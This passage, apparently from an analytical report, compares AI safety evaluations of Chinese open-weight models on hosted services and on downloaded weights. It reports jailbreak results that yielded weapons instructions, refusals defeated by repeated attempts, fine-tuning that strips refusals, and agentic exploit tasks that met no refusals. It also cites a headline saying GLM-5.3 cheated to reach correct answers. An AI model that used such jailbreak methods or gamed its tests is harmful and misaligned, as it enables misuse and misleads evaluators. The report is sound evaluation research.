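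HarmBench scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) gave the May 2024 version of GPT-4o a score equivalent to 82.9, whereas DeepSeek gave the same version 72.7. Kaiyom and colleagues used 321 prompts and averaged the verdicts of two grading models. They also found that automatically generated jailbreaks lowered HarmBench scores by 25.9 per cent on average, and DeepSeek's report does not specify whether its test included them. The gap between R1's two scores is more reliable than either score, because both came from the same prompts and grader.

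#### The columns that came from Stanford

DeepSeek copied four of the six columns in April 2025 from the leaderboard of HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). These columns cover simple unsafe requests, social bias, attacks written by human testers, and a mixed set that also penalises a model for refusing harmless questions. R1's scores on the four range from 95.3 to 97.5.

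Whether those scores belong to the hosted service or to the bare weights depends on where HELM sent its prompts. HELM's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, list R1 without naming a host. They name Together AI, a third-party host, for the later R1-0528, but the first version may have run elsewhere. One of the R1 runs dates from 7 February 2025, within weeks of the model's release (Stanford CRFM, 2025), and the hidden-reasoning version followed on 13 February (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

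How to read DeepSeek's averages depends on which service HELM used. If HELM used a third-party host, DeepSeek's filter did not affect the four scores. They would then belong in the unfiltered average, but the filtered average would include four scores earned without the filter. That error would be small, since perfect scores on all four would raise the average by only 2.4 points. If HELM used DeepSeek's own API, the filter may have raised the scores, and the average for the model without the filter could be well below 85.9. DeepSeek ran the fifth test, Do-Not-Answer, itself, but published only one score, 94.8, so it is also unclear whether that score includes the filter.

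### Fifty languages

DeepSeek also translated its in-house questions into 50 languages. It translated the whole set for widely used languages and a sample for the others, which produced 9,330 questions. A safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none. R1 scored 85.9 per cent of the possible points with the filter and 74.2 per cent without it. V3 scored 86.5 and 75.3 per cent. (That R1's filtered score here equals its unfiltered average on the public benchmarks is a coincidence.)

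This scoring heavily rewards blocking. The score is *s* + 0.8*j*, where *s* is the percentage of safe answers and *j* is the percentage of rejections. A service that rejected every question would score 80, more than R1 scored without its filter, so the rise of 11.7 points is not evidence of better answers.

Applying the formula to the earlier results for Chinese and English shows how this can happen. R1 would score 69.2 + 0.8 × 5.6, or 73.7, without the filter and 64.2 + 0.8 × 27.3, or 86.0, with it. The score rises by more than 12 points even though the share of safe answers falls by five points. Both results are close to the scores for 50 languages, so the same thing probably happened there. DeepSeek did not report the unsafe and rejection rates separately for those languages, but the formula implies that the unsafe rate was at most 14.1 per cent with the filter and 25.8 per cent without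 it.

The filter raised the average score almost as much across 50 languages as it would have in Chinese and English, so it evidently worked in more than those two. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that translating a prompt doesn't always get around the keyword list, though the filter may still have done little in a few languages. Without the filter, R1 scored at least 60 in every language. Guo and colleagues call a language high-risk if the score is below 60.

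### Who can check the figures

DeepSeek wrote the in-house questions, collected the templates, instructed the grader and built the filter, and it had an interest in showing that the filter works. It had much less reason to exaggerate how badly R1 behaves without a filter, since publishing a figure of 85.9 per cent is awkward for a company that has released the model's weights. The same report still describes the unfiltered model's safety as "moderate", which fits the results on the plain questions but not those on the jailbreak test.

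Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) described DeepSeek as the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. Peer review lends the work some weight, but the safety figures are in the supplement, which Nature labels as unedited and in the form the authors provided. Reading the supplement also doesn't check the figures as repeating the tests would.

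R1's weights are public and do not change, so anyone with enough computing power can run them on HarmBench or a similar set of questions to check the unfiltered results. Outsiders cannot repeat the filtered tests, which depended on DeepSeek's servers as they were in 2025 and on a keyword list that outsiders have not seen. DeepSeek has since replaced the models and added the "safety_check" setting to its API, so the 4.3 per cent figure cannot be used as a measure of V4.1-Flash's safety, either in the app or through the API. HELM is unlikely to provide newer figures, because its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

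## What outside testers found on hosted services

Outsiders cannot repeat DeepSeek's filtered tests, but they can send their own requests to a hosted service and record the responses, as several groups have done with Chinese models. They found signs that DeepSeek's service is stricter on political and religious subjects than a copy of the model running elsewhere. Most of their requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks succeeded.

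A refusal from a hosted service is harder to interpret than an answer, because it may come from the model or from a filter. If the service gives a dangerous answer, neither the model nor a filter blocked the request, and an unaltered download of the model would very probably answer too, provided that the company hosts the same version it publishes.

### The same model on and off DeepSeek's servers

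In early 2025, soon after R1 came out, the magazine WIRED tested the model for political censorship in DeepSeek's own app, on the third-party host Together AI, and on a local machine. Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that the censorship was present both in the application and in the model's training. Moving the model off DeepSeek's servers therefore removed only the application's censorship. In the local copy, R1's written-out reasoning included a note to "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution and to focus only on the positive aspects of the Chinese Communist Party.

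TechCrunch ran a quick check and also found clear censorship. It called its copy of R1 "locally run", but the copy ran on Groq, a third-party host that could have added its own filter. Neither check measured how often R1 censored its answers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) also investigated R1's refusals on subjects that are sensitive in China.

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, from the same research group as *Dual Standards*, reports a comparison with far more data. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages, and presented the work at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. The only model they tested both through its developer's API and as weights on their own servers was V3-0324, a March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3. They did not test DeepSeek's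 app or website.

The researchers distinguished hard moderation, meaning an outright refusal or an empty reply, from soft moderation, which covered evasive answers, long disclaimers, missing details, changes of subject and false information. A reply that met both descriptions counted only as hard, so the soft figure excludes outright blocks. The hard figure combines those blocks with the model's own refusals, because the judges looked only at the text of a reply and could not see what had produced it.

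According to the abstract, DeepSeek's soft moderation was 15.2 per cent higher, in relative terms, when the model ran locally than when it ran through the API. The results section gives the soft rates the other way round, which suggests that they are reversed in the abstract. A higher local rate would be surprising, because the local copy has no filter. A filter on the API could in theory produce this pattern by turning evasive answers into outright blocks, which count as hard moderation. But then the API should have had more hard moderation than the local copy, and it had slightly less.

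| Measure | DeepSeek's API (%) | Local copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft moderation | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Hard moderation | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| All moderation, statements on religion written for China | 41.4 | about 24 |
| Replies that two judging models both found factually wrong | 6.38 | 6.87 |

The API's soft rate is 3.6 points above the local one, a relative difference of between 15 and 16 per cent. That is close to the abstract's figure but in the opposite direction. The discussion also describes the API as the more cautious version and suggests that it may have additional safety layers, but the conclusion repeats the abstract's claim. The abstract and the conclusion most likely swap the API and the local version, so anyone who cites the paper as evidence that local copies are more evasive would be repeating that mistake.

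The gap is probably not due to chance. The API figure rests on about 75,000 replies, gathered through connections in 12 countries, and the design implies about a twelfth as many for the local copy. But the gap isn't clear evidence of DeepSeek's risk control system, since blocked answers should raise the share of outright refusals. A hidden system prompt or different generation settings could make replies more evasive without blocking them. The researchers left every setting at its default, and the defaults of DeepSeek's API may differ from those of the software on the researchers' own servers.

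DeepSeek's service probably had some measure aimed at Chinese subjects, since a change in general settings would be unlikely to produce a gap of 17 points on statements about religion in China but only a small one overall. This evidence should be treated with some caution, since Lipphardt and colleagues highlighted these statements because the models differed so widely on them.

Much of the political control is in the weights, as WIRED had found with R1. On all the statements written for China, the three Chinese models that ran locally (V3-0324 and two Qwen models) moderated 36 per cent of replies, compared with about 22 per cent for the other local models and 47 per cent for DeepSeek's API. One of the local Qwen models, which no filter on Alibaba's servers could have affected, replied to a question about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims that the Chinese government had always respected and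 protected ethnic minorities.

These results have little bearing on dangerous requests. Of the 1,118 statements in the study, 550 are about politics and 228 about religion. Only 106 are in the miscellaneous category, which includes questions such as how to build a bomb, and the overall comparison of the API with the local copy combines all subjects. The researchers also counted a reply as softly moderated if the model disagreed with a hateful remark, so a higher rate could reflect either more civil replies or better protection.

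The measured rate of soft moderation also depends heavily on which model classifies the replies. Across all the models tested, a classifier trained by the researchers found soft moderation in 54 per cent of replies, while two general-purpose models found it in about 16 per cent. The researchers checked more than 12,000 classifications by hand and sided with their own classifier in 91 per cent of cases.

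### Weapons instructions from DeepSeek's website

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tested whether DeepSeek's own website would give dangerous answers. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, published in the group's newsletter, Lingua Sinica, in December 2025, reports that jailbreaks in English easily produced accurate instructions for making seven substances and weapons, including fentanyl, anthrax and Semtex. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max chatbot also gave detailed recipes for all seven. The article says that the technique is simple and takes five minutes, and that OpenAI blocked it long ago.

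These are the most direct outside tests of DeepSeek's filter, but the article says only that the risk control system was "presumably active" on the website. There is also some doubt about which model was tested, because the article refers to R1 without dating the tests, and DeepSeek changes the model behind its website from time to time. The Qwen result is clearer because Alibaba did not publish the weights of a Max model until August 2026, so the answers must have come from a model on Alibaba's servers.

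DeepSeek had reported an unsafe rate of 4.3 per cent for jailbreaks with its filter on. Both findings can be true, because that figure is an average over more than 2,000 jailbreak templates, and a single template may work nearly every time. If every attempt had a 4.3 per cent chance of success, a tester would need about 16 attempts for an even chance of at least one unsafe answer. Getting seven sets of instructions with little effort suggests that this technique worked far more often than the average. How much more often is unclear, because the article does not give the number of attempts or failures. It also does not explain how the group, whose field is media and politics, checked that the instructions were accurate.

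For comparison, the article cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in which some unnamed models took up to seven hours to jailbreak. That is far longer than five minutes, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the institute tested different models and may have used a stricter definition of a successful jailbreak.

OpenAI used another safeguard, closing the testers' accounts after they had tried just one of the prompts. The article mentions no such step by DeepSeek or Alibaba. A ban stops a user from asking for six more answers from the same account, though it doesn't undo one that a filter has already missed.

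### Cyber and biology tasks on GLM-5.2

Attackers may want a model to do technical work as well as answer questions. In August 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on such work in offensive cyber operations and dual-use biology (biology that can serve ordinary research or cause harm). SaferAI reportedly used Z.ai's public API.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, so its help would have been useful.

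The Next Web does not say whether SaferAI tested the hosted model or the downloaded weights, and it presents the result as a warning about the protections that disappear when someone downloads the weights. If SaferAI did use the public API, the result instead suggests that the hosted service had little protection for these tasks in the first place. That would fit with Z.ai offering moderation as a separate tool.

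The article doesn't give the number of tasks either, so readers can't tell how low a refusal rate "none" implies. Zero refusals in 20 tasks would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 300 tasks, the upper limit would be about 1 per cent.

Z.ai had not published a safety framework for GLM-5.2. It was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Z.ai also set up tiered access, under which only selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Limiting who can send requests protects against misuse without relying on a filter to detect dangerous ones.

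### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. The study does not specify which copy of the model the institutes tested. Since the weights were not yet public, they almost certainly tested a hosted copy, most likely through Moonshot's own API.

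According to the assessment, the institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". This also suggests that they used a hosted service, because if Moonshot had given them the weights privately, they would have controlled the hosting and had less reason to leave tests out. The assessment does not explain the restriction. One possible reason is that government testers are unwilling to send confidential test material to a company's servers, which would limit what they can learn about any model that is available only as a hosted service.

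Both tests they ran were agentic, meaning the model works through a long task by itself, issuing commands and using the results to choose its next step. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, the model tries to turn each of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent but never reached the most severe level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target.

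The other test, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders, and nothing happens when an action would set off an alarm, so a real network would be harder to attack.

The safeguards on Kimi K3 did not prevent the model from attempting either kind of work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* makes a slightly stronger claim, that the model helped "without pushback". The assessment doesn't count refusals, so the model may have sometimes refused before continuing. In separate tests of GLM-5.2's weights, CAISI also found that the safeguards allowed agentic exploit work.

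Each of the ten attempts on the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens, so together they may have sent as many as a billion tokens of attack planning, commands and output through the host's servers. The assessment mentions no closed account despite this volume of traffic. This is still a weak test of Moonshot's monitoring, because the company may have known who the testers were and left them alone.

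The assessment covers only cyber tasks, and it does not show how Kimi K3's filters would have handled a request for a nerve agent or the same cyber tasks typed into the app. If the institutes used Moonshot's API, its filter did not react often enough to stop the work, if it reacted at all.

### Why the safeguards let the tasks through

When a hosted service refuses nothing, the filter and the model's own training have both let the request pass, and the reasons may differ.

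The rules that the filters were built to satisfy may partly explain their behaviour. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford University, who notes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. DeepSeek's strictness on religion in China fits that description. Its API moderated 41.4 per cent of replies, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini moderated 1.7 per cent on the same statements.

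But the rules cannot be the whole explanation. In DeepSeek's own tests, its filter worked best on crime, and the company's review standards prohibit the kind of recipes that the China Media Project obtained. If the filter was on, it failed to block something it was designed to block.

In the cyber tests, the form of the task may matter more than its subject. An agentic task consists largely of program code, commands and error messages, much of which would look the same if a programmer were repairing the software. A keyword list like DeepSeek's therefore has little to match, and a model that reviews one exchange at a time may never get enough context to identify the task's purpose. It is unknown whether Moonshot and Z.ai filter this way. The explanation also fits SaferAI's biology tasks less well if they were ordinary questions and answers.

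APIs may have weaker filters than apps. DeepSeek's API, for example, leaves its stronger check off by default. One argument for this default is that business customers may have lawful reasons to process violent or technical material. SaferAI's result and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 would both fit a lightly filtered API, but the China Media Project also got dangerous answers from a website and a chatbot. None of these testers sent the same dangerous requests to both the app and the API of a Chinese service.

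The most likely reason the models themselves did not refuse is that the tasks did not look malicious, or looked like work the developer wanted to permit. Security staff write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, and they attack their own networks to test them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web. A developer that wants security staff as customers has a reason not to train its model to refuse such work, so some of the missing refusals may be deliberate.

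In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests but complied in 64 per cent of cases when the harmful purpose was disguised, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The model evidently has trained refusals, and they depend on the request's apparent purpose.

Even so, other safeguards do react to tasks like these. Claude Opus 4.7 consistently refused SaferAI's cyber tasks. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models in their comparison to reduce refusals, which would have been pointless if the tasks triggered no filters. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, using the officially released weights, and met no refusals in 13 offensive scenarios. Those tasks explicitly called for attacks, according to Realtid.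 The word "attack" was clearly not enough to make the model refuse, though it may have complied because a simulated network resembles an authorised exercise.

Irregular's test ran without a developer's filter, and the outcome was the same as in the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which probably ran on hosted services. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that hosting added little protection against agentic cyber work in the summer of 2026.

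An evaluator could test these explanations by sending the same plain questions and agentic tasks to an app, to an API at each filter setting, and to an unaltered local copy of the model. If APIs have weaker filters, the app would block questions that the API answers. If the filters miss agentic work because they read one exchange at a time, the app and the API would both block the plain questions but allow the longer tasks. If refusals depend on how harmful a task looks, they would become more common as the harmful purpose became more explicit, even on the local copy.

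## What a test of downloaded weights can and cannot show

Running a model's downloaded weights on a private server removes the developer's filters from the test, so every refusal comes from the model itself. People often call the result "the safety of the weights", but that phrase can refer to three different measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measurement | Question it answers | How evaluators obtain it |
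|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate as shipped | How easily can someone misuse an unaltered copy through prompts alone? | Send harmful requests to the model, with or without jailbreaks |
| Refusal rate after alteration | How well do trained refusals hold up against a user who tries to remove them? | Alter a copy, then send the same requests |
| Worst-case capability | How much could the model help with serious harm if it never refused? | Remove the refusals, train the copy further in a dangerous field and test its skill |

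A model might, for example, refuse to write ransomware for use against a hospital, but agree every time after somebody alters the model. Losing the refusals matters mainly if the ransomware works, because they were then the only protection in the download.

### Refusals as shipped

DeepSeek's unfiltered results for R1, like most published safety scores for open weights, are refusal rates for the model as released. They apply to people who write prompts but don't alter the model, including customers of a third-party host that adds no filter. They show only how easy it is to misuse the model through prompting, and they depend heavily on the prompts tested.

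CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US Military Academy, tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with single questions. It used no jailbreaks and did not try again after a refusal. It describes every figure as a lower bound, since an ordinary user would soon rephrase a refused question. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on DeepSeek's own API, refused every direct harmful request but almost none under adversarial prompting. The first result alone would make the model look very safe.

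Repetition also weakens a refusal. If a model refuses a task 80 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, it will refuse ten attempts in a row only about 11 per cent of the time. Someone running the weights at home can try as often as they like. (Real attempts are not fully independent, because some requests draw a refusal nearly every time.)

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, for example, UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks and found that safeguards barely interfered. V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. UK AISI did not use the developers' own services for these models, so the result does not show how well DeepSeek's or Z.ai's filters work.

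Newer models have behaved similarly. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 task phases, some of which required a working demonstration of a software flaw or a full exploit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ten times and GLM 5.3 never. The models' built-in refusals offer almost no protection against this kind of work, even before anyone alters the weights.

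### Refusals after alteration

Anyone who has the weights can remove trained refusals. Refusal training is one of the few safeguards that still apply once the weights are public, but AISI calls it "often easily reversible".

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reduced the refusal rate of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while keeping its scores on general benchmarks. The same is probably possible for almost any current open model, so the refusal rate after alteration is of little use by itself. The effort needed to remove the refusals would be more informative.

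Researchers have tried to raise that effort by training models to resist tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews these defences. The researchers who design them often report that they withstand hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best lasts only several hundred training steps. If a defence did withstand thousands of steps, an attacker might still need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome it. Casper and colleagues also note that the field has no standard unit for this effort; researchers may count it in training steps, tokens or computing power.

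*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document by Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that the average user's skill is a poor guide to the risk because people share altered copies. It also warns that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A hospital that trains a downloaded model on its own paperwork could therefore make the model less guarded, and it would not know unless it repeated the safety tests afterwards.

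### Estimating the worst case

If an attacker can remove the refusals, the risk depends on what the model can do without them. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure those capabilities before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one as good from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss further themselves, as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

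The researchers made one version for biology by training it on material about biology and on using a web browser. They made another for cyberattacks by training it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text). They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and also compared the biology version with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

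OpenAI's threshold for concern was the level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four benchmarks and did worse on the other three. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, slightly better than R1-0528 at finding errors in lab protocols, and indistinguishable from all three Chinese models on long questions about biological threats. It clearly beat all three only at troubleshooting experiments. The cyber version never beat o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI reported in the gpt-oss model card that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

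Refusals have to be removed before anyone measures capability, because a score lowered by refusals can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. On the benchmark of long questions about biological threats, gpt-oss as released scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

Some later reports still mix refusals with wrong answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the refusal rate and the accuracy excluding refusals separately for one biology test. On three others, it counts any answer that doesn't match the reference as wrong, so a low score could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer.

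#### What the comparison leaves open

Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the extra training they gave gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that their results therefore underestimate those models' worst-case capabilities. This strengthens their case for releasing gpt-oss, since its lead would probably have been even smaller if the Chinese models had been trained the same way. But the study gives only a minimum for the Chinese models' capabilities, so it cannot be used to judge whether those models were safe to release.

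A small lead over existing models is also a weak standard if every developer uses it, because each release can look harmless next to the last one while models gradually approach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. The review covered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published its criteria for High. Without those criteria, readers who see the altered model's scores cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

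### Worst-case tests since gpt-oss

Few developers have reported similar work. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found that only the documentation for gpt-oss mentioned tests on altered copies. The reports on Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 did not mention any, though their developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

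The later *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses the Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming. The model rarely refused to answer in tests of biological knowledge and experimental design, and the report concludes that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe.

The best public evidence on the leading Chinese models comes from government tests of unaltered copies. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on 70 short cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long simulated attacks. That put the best open model four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Within weeks, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 stronger than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on an exploit benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent.

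These tests did not involve training the models for attack, and AISI expects its setup to slightly underestimate what open models can do. The underestimate may be small for cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and additional training barely improved its scores. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also attempted nearly every task, which suggests that their measured results are fairly close to the worst case.

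However, that inference rests on one model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the model's failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early. Newer models are much better at long tasks, so specialised training might now help them more. The reassuring finding about gpt-oss doesn't apply to newer models, because o3 is no longer near the frontier.

Biological capability is harder to judge from tests of unaltered models, because a model may refuse questions it could answer. A Chinese developer has now endorsed testing altered copies. Tse and colleagues write that developers should assess an open model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it through fine-tuning, and that tests under hostile fine-tuning are necessary before release. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release because Z.ai published the weights only after completing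 safety evaluations, but they do not say whether those evaluations included an altered copy.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Users can remove a filter or a trained refusal more easily than they can supply knowledge the model never learned. Choosing what goes into the training data is therefore the most promising safeguard that still works after the weights are downloaded, and the evidence for it is strongest in biology.

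In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on all the available text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filters used a keyword list, and in some versions a classifier then checked the flagged documents. The stricter filter removed 8 to 10 per cent of documents. DeepSeek's risk control system has a similar structure, but it works on conversations instead of training documents.

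The filtered models performed much worse on the dangerous subjects and as well as before on unrelated ones. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand.

The protection fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put relevant text in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, and a model with a search tool could find such text itself. A second defence helped against supplied text, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined such text with further training.

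Their models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. It is unclear whether a much larger model would need stricter filtering because it can learn more from the few dangerous documents the filter misses.

OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in the training data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had not had this reduction, and found no substantial difference in biological skill. A model can apparently learn the same things from half the text, so this is weak evidence that removing the material altogether would not work. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity.

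In cyber, they consider it an open question whether filtering can work at all, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Finding a flaw in order to repair it, for example, is also much of an attacker's work. Material in the prompt is a bigger problem for filtering in cyber than in biology, since an attacker usually gives the model the program or network to study. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with this doubt. Removing cybersecurity data lowered the model's score on the company's own test only modestly, and the result doesn't show whether further training would reverse the loss.

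Other approaches are at an earlier stage. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes research into separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. Tse and colleagues mention work on confining selected skills to a part of the model that the developer could withhold at release. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

### Why unaltered weights can behave differently

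Two people who download the same model may run different systems, even if neither deliberately alters it. One common difference is numerical precision. To save memory, a host can store each weight with fewer digits (quantization), which slightly changes the model's calculations. Casper and colleagues list quantization among the changes that can impair a model's safety.

The text around a request can vary too. Each host or user chooses a system prompt, which may instruct the model to be cautious or permissive, or may be left blank. Software also formats the conversation with a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A model trained to refuse in one format may refuse less reliably in another. Users can also turn written-out reasoning on or off in many models.

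A third-party host may also add a filter. An evaluator who believes there is no filter will attribute its blocks to the weights, which makes the downloaded model look safer than it is. *CyberDualEval* reduced this uncertainty by fixing which endpoints served the open models on OpenRouter. It describes these as running "at maximum quantization", which could mean either the highest precision or the heaviest compression.

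Tests of the same named model can differ in several ways, as Agarwal (2026) shows in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*. He tested Kimi K3 on the developer's own service, with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. He also tested the official weights on a third-party host, compressed to the four-bit MXFP4 format, with reasoning off and no filter. Because the filter and the reasoning setting changed together, a difference between the results could come from either. Another run on the third-party host with reasoning on would help to separate their effects.

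## How the choice of artifact changes comparisons with American models

Testers who compare a Chinese model with an American one often use a different kind of artifact for each. Most leading American models are available only as hosted services, so testers usually have to include whatever filters the developer runs. If the Chinese model has open weights, testers can use the developer's service, a third-party host or a private copy. In DeepSeek's own figures for R1, this choice determines whether R1 or the American model looks safer.

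### Splitting the gap

DeepSeek also put the plain questions from its in-house test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hosted model from Anthropic, which gave unsafe answers 10.7 per cent of the time. R1 did so 25.2 per cent of the time without DeepSeek's filter and 8.5 per cent with it. Adding the filter therefore took R1's rate from 14.5 percentage points above Claude's to 2.2 points below it.

The gap between R1's weights and Claude is the sum of two parts:

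(R1 weights − Claude) = (R1 weights − R1 service) + (R1 service − Claude)

14.5 = 16.7 + (−2.2)

The 16.7 points are the effect of DeepSeek's filter, and the −2.2 points are the difference between the two services as customers would find them. Adding or removing the filter shifts R1's comparison by more than the whole gap, so the order reverses.

The reversal is less certain than the original gap of 14.5 points, which chance cannot explain. If both models answered all 1,120 questions, the 2.2-point reversal is about 25 answers, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 13 even if the services were equally safe. A cautious reading is that the filter brought R1 level with Claude.

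With a jailbreak attached to the questions, R1's unsafe rate was 85.9 per cent without the filter and 4.3 per cent with it, so the choice of artifact shifts any comparison by 81.6 points. An American model that gave unsafe answers to 30 per cent of the same prompts would look 55.9 points safer than R1's weights but 25.7 points less safe than R1's hosted service. The choice of artifact would reverse the order for any American model with a rate between 4.3 and 85.9 per cent.

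The gap can also be split on the American side:

(R1 weights − Claude service) = (R1 weights − Claude weights) + (Claude weights − Claude service)

Here the first part comes from differences in the two models' training, and the second from any filters that Anthropic runs. DeepSeek could not measure either part because it had no access to Claude's weights. The 14.5-point difference could therefore reflect better refusal training at Anthropic, its filters, or both.

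### GLM-5.2 against hosted American models

CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government, made the same kind of comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026). It ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and added no filter, to match what a self-hosting user would have. It tested the American models, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as the public can use them, through APIs with the developers' system-level safeguards on, including any classifiers for particular subjects.

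For its capability tests, CAISI instead used versions of the American models Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with system-level safeguards switched off, because it wanted to measure the most each model could do.

| Type of test | GLM-5.2 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and resistance to hijacking | Unaltered weights, no filter | System-level safeguards on |
| Capability | Unaltered weights, no filter | System-level safeguards off |

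Every model kept its trained refusals in both kinds of test. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own API might produce different results from CAISI's, especially on safeguards and security.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective against it of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But on ten agentic tasks that involved building exploits, it never refused in up to 300 messages per task.

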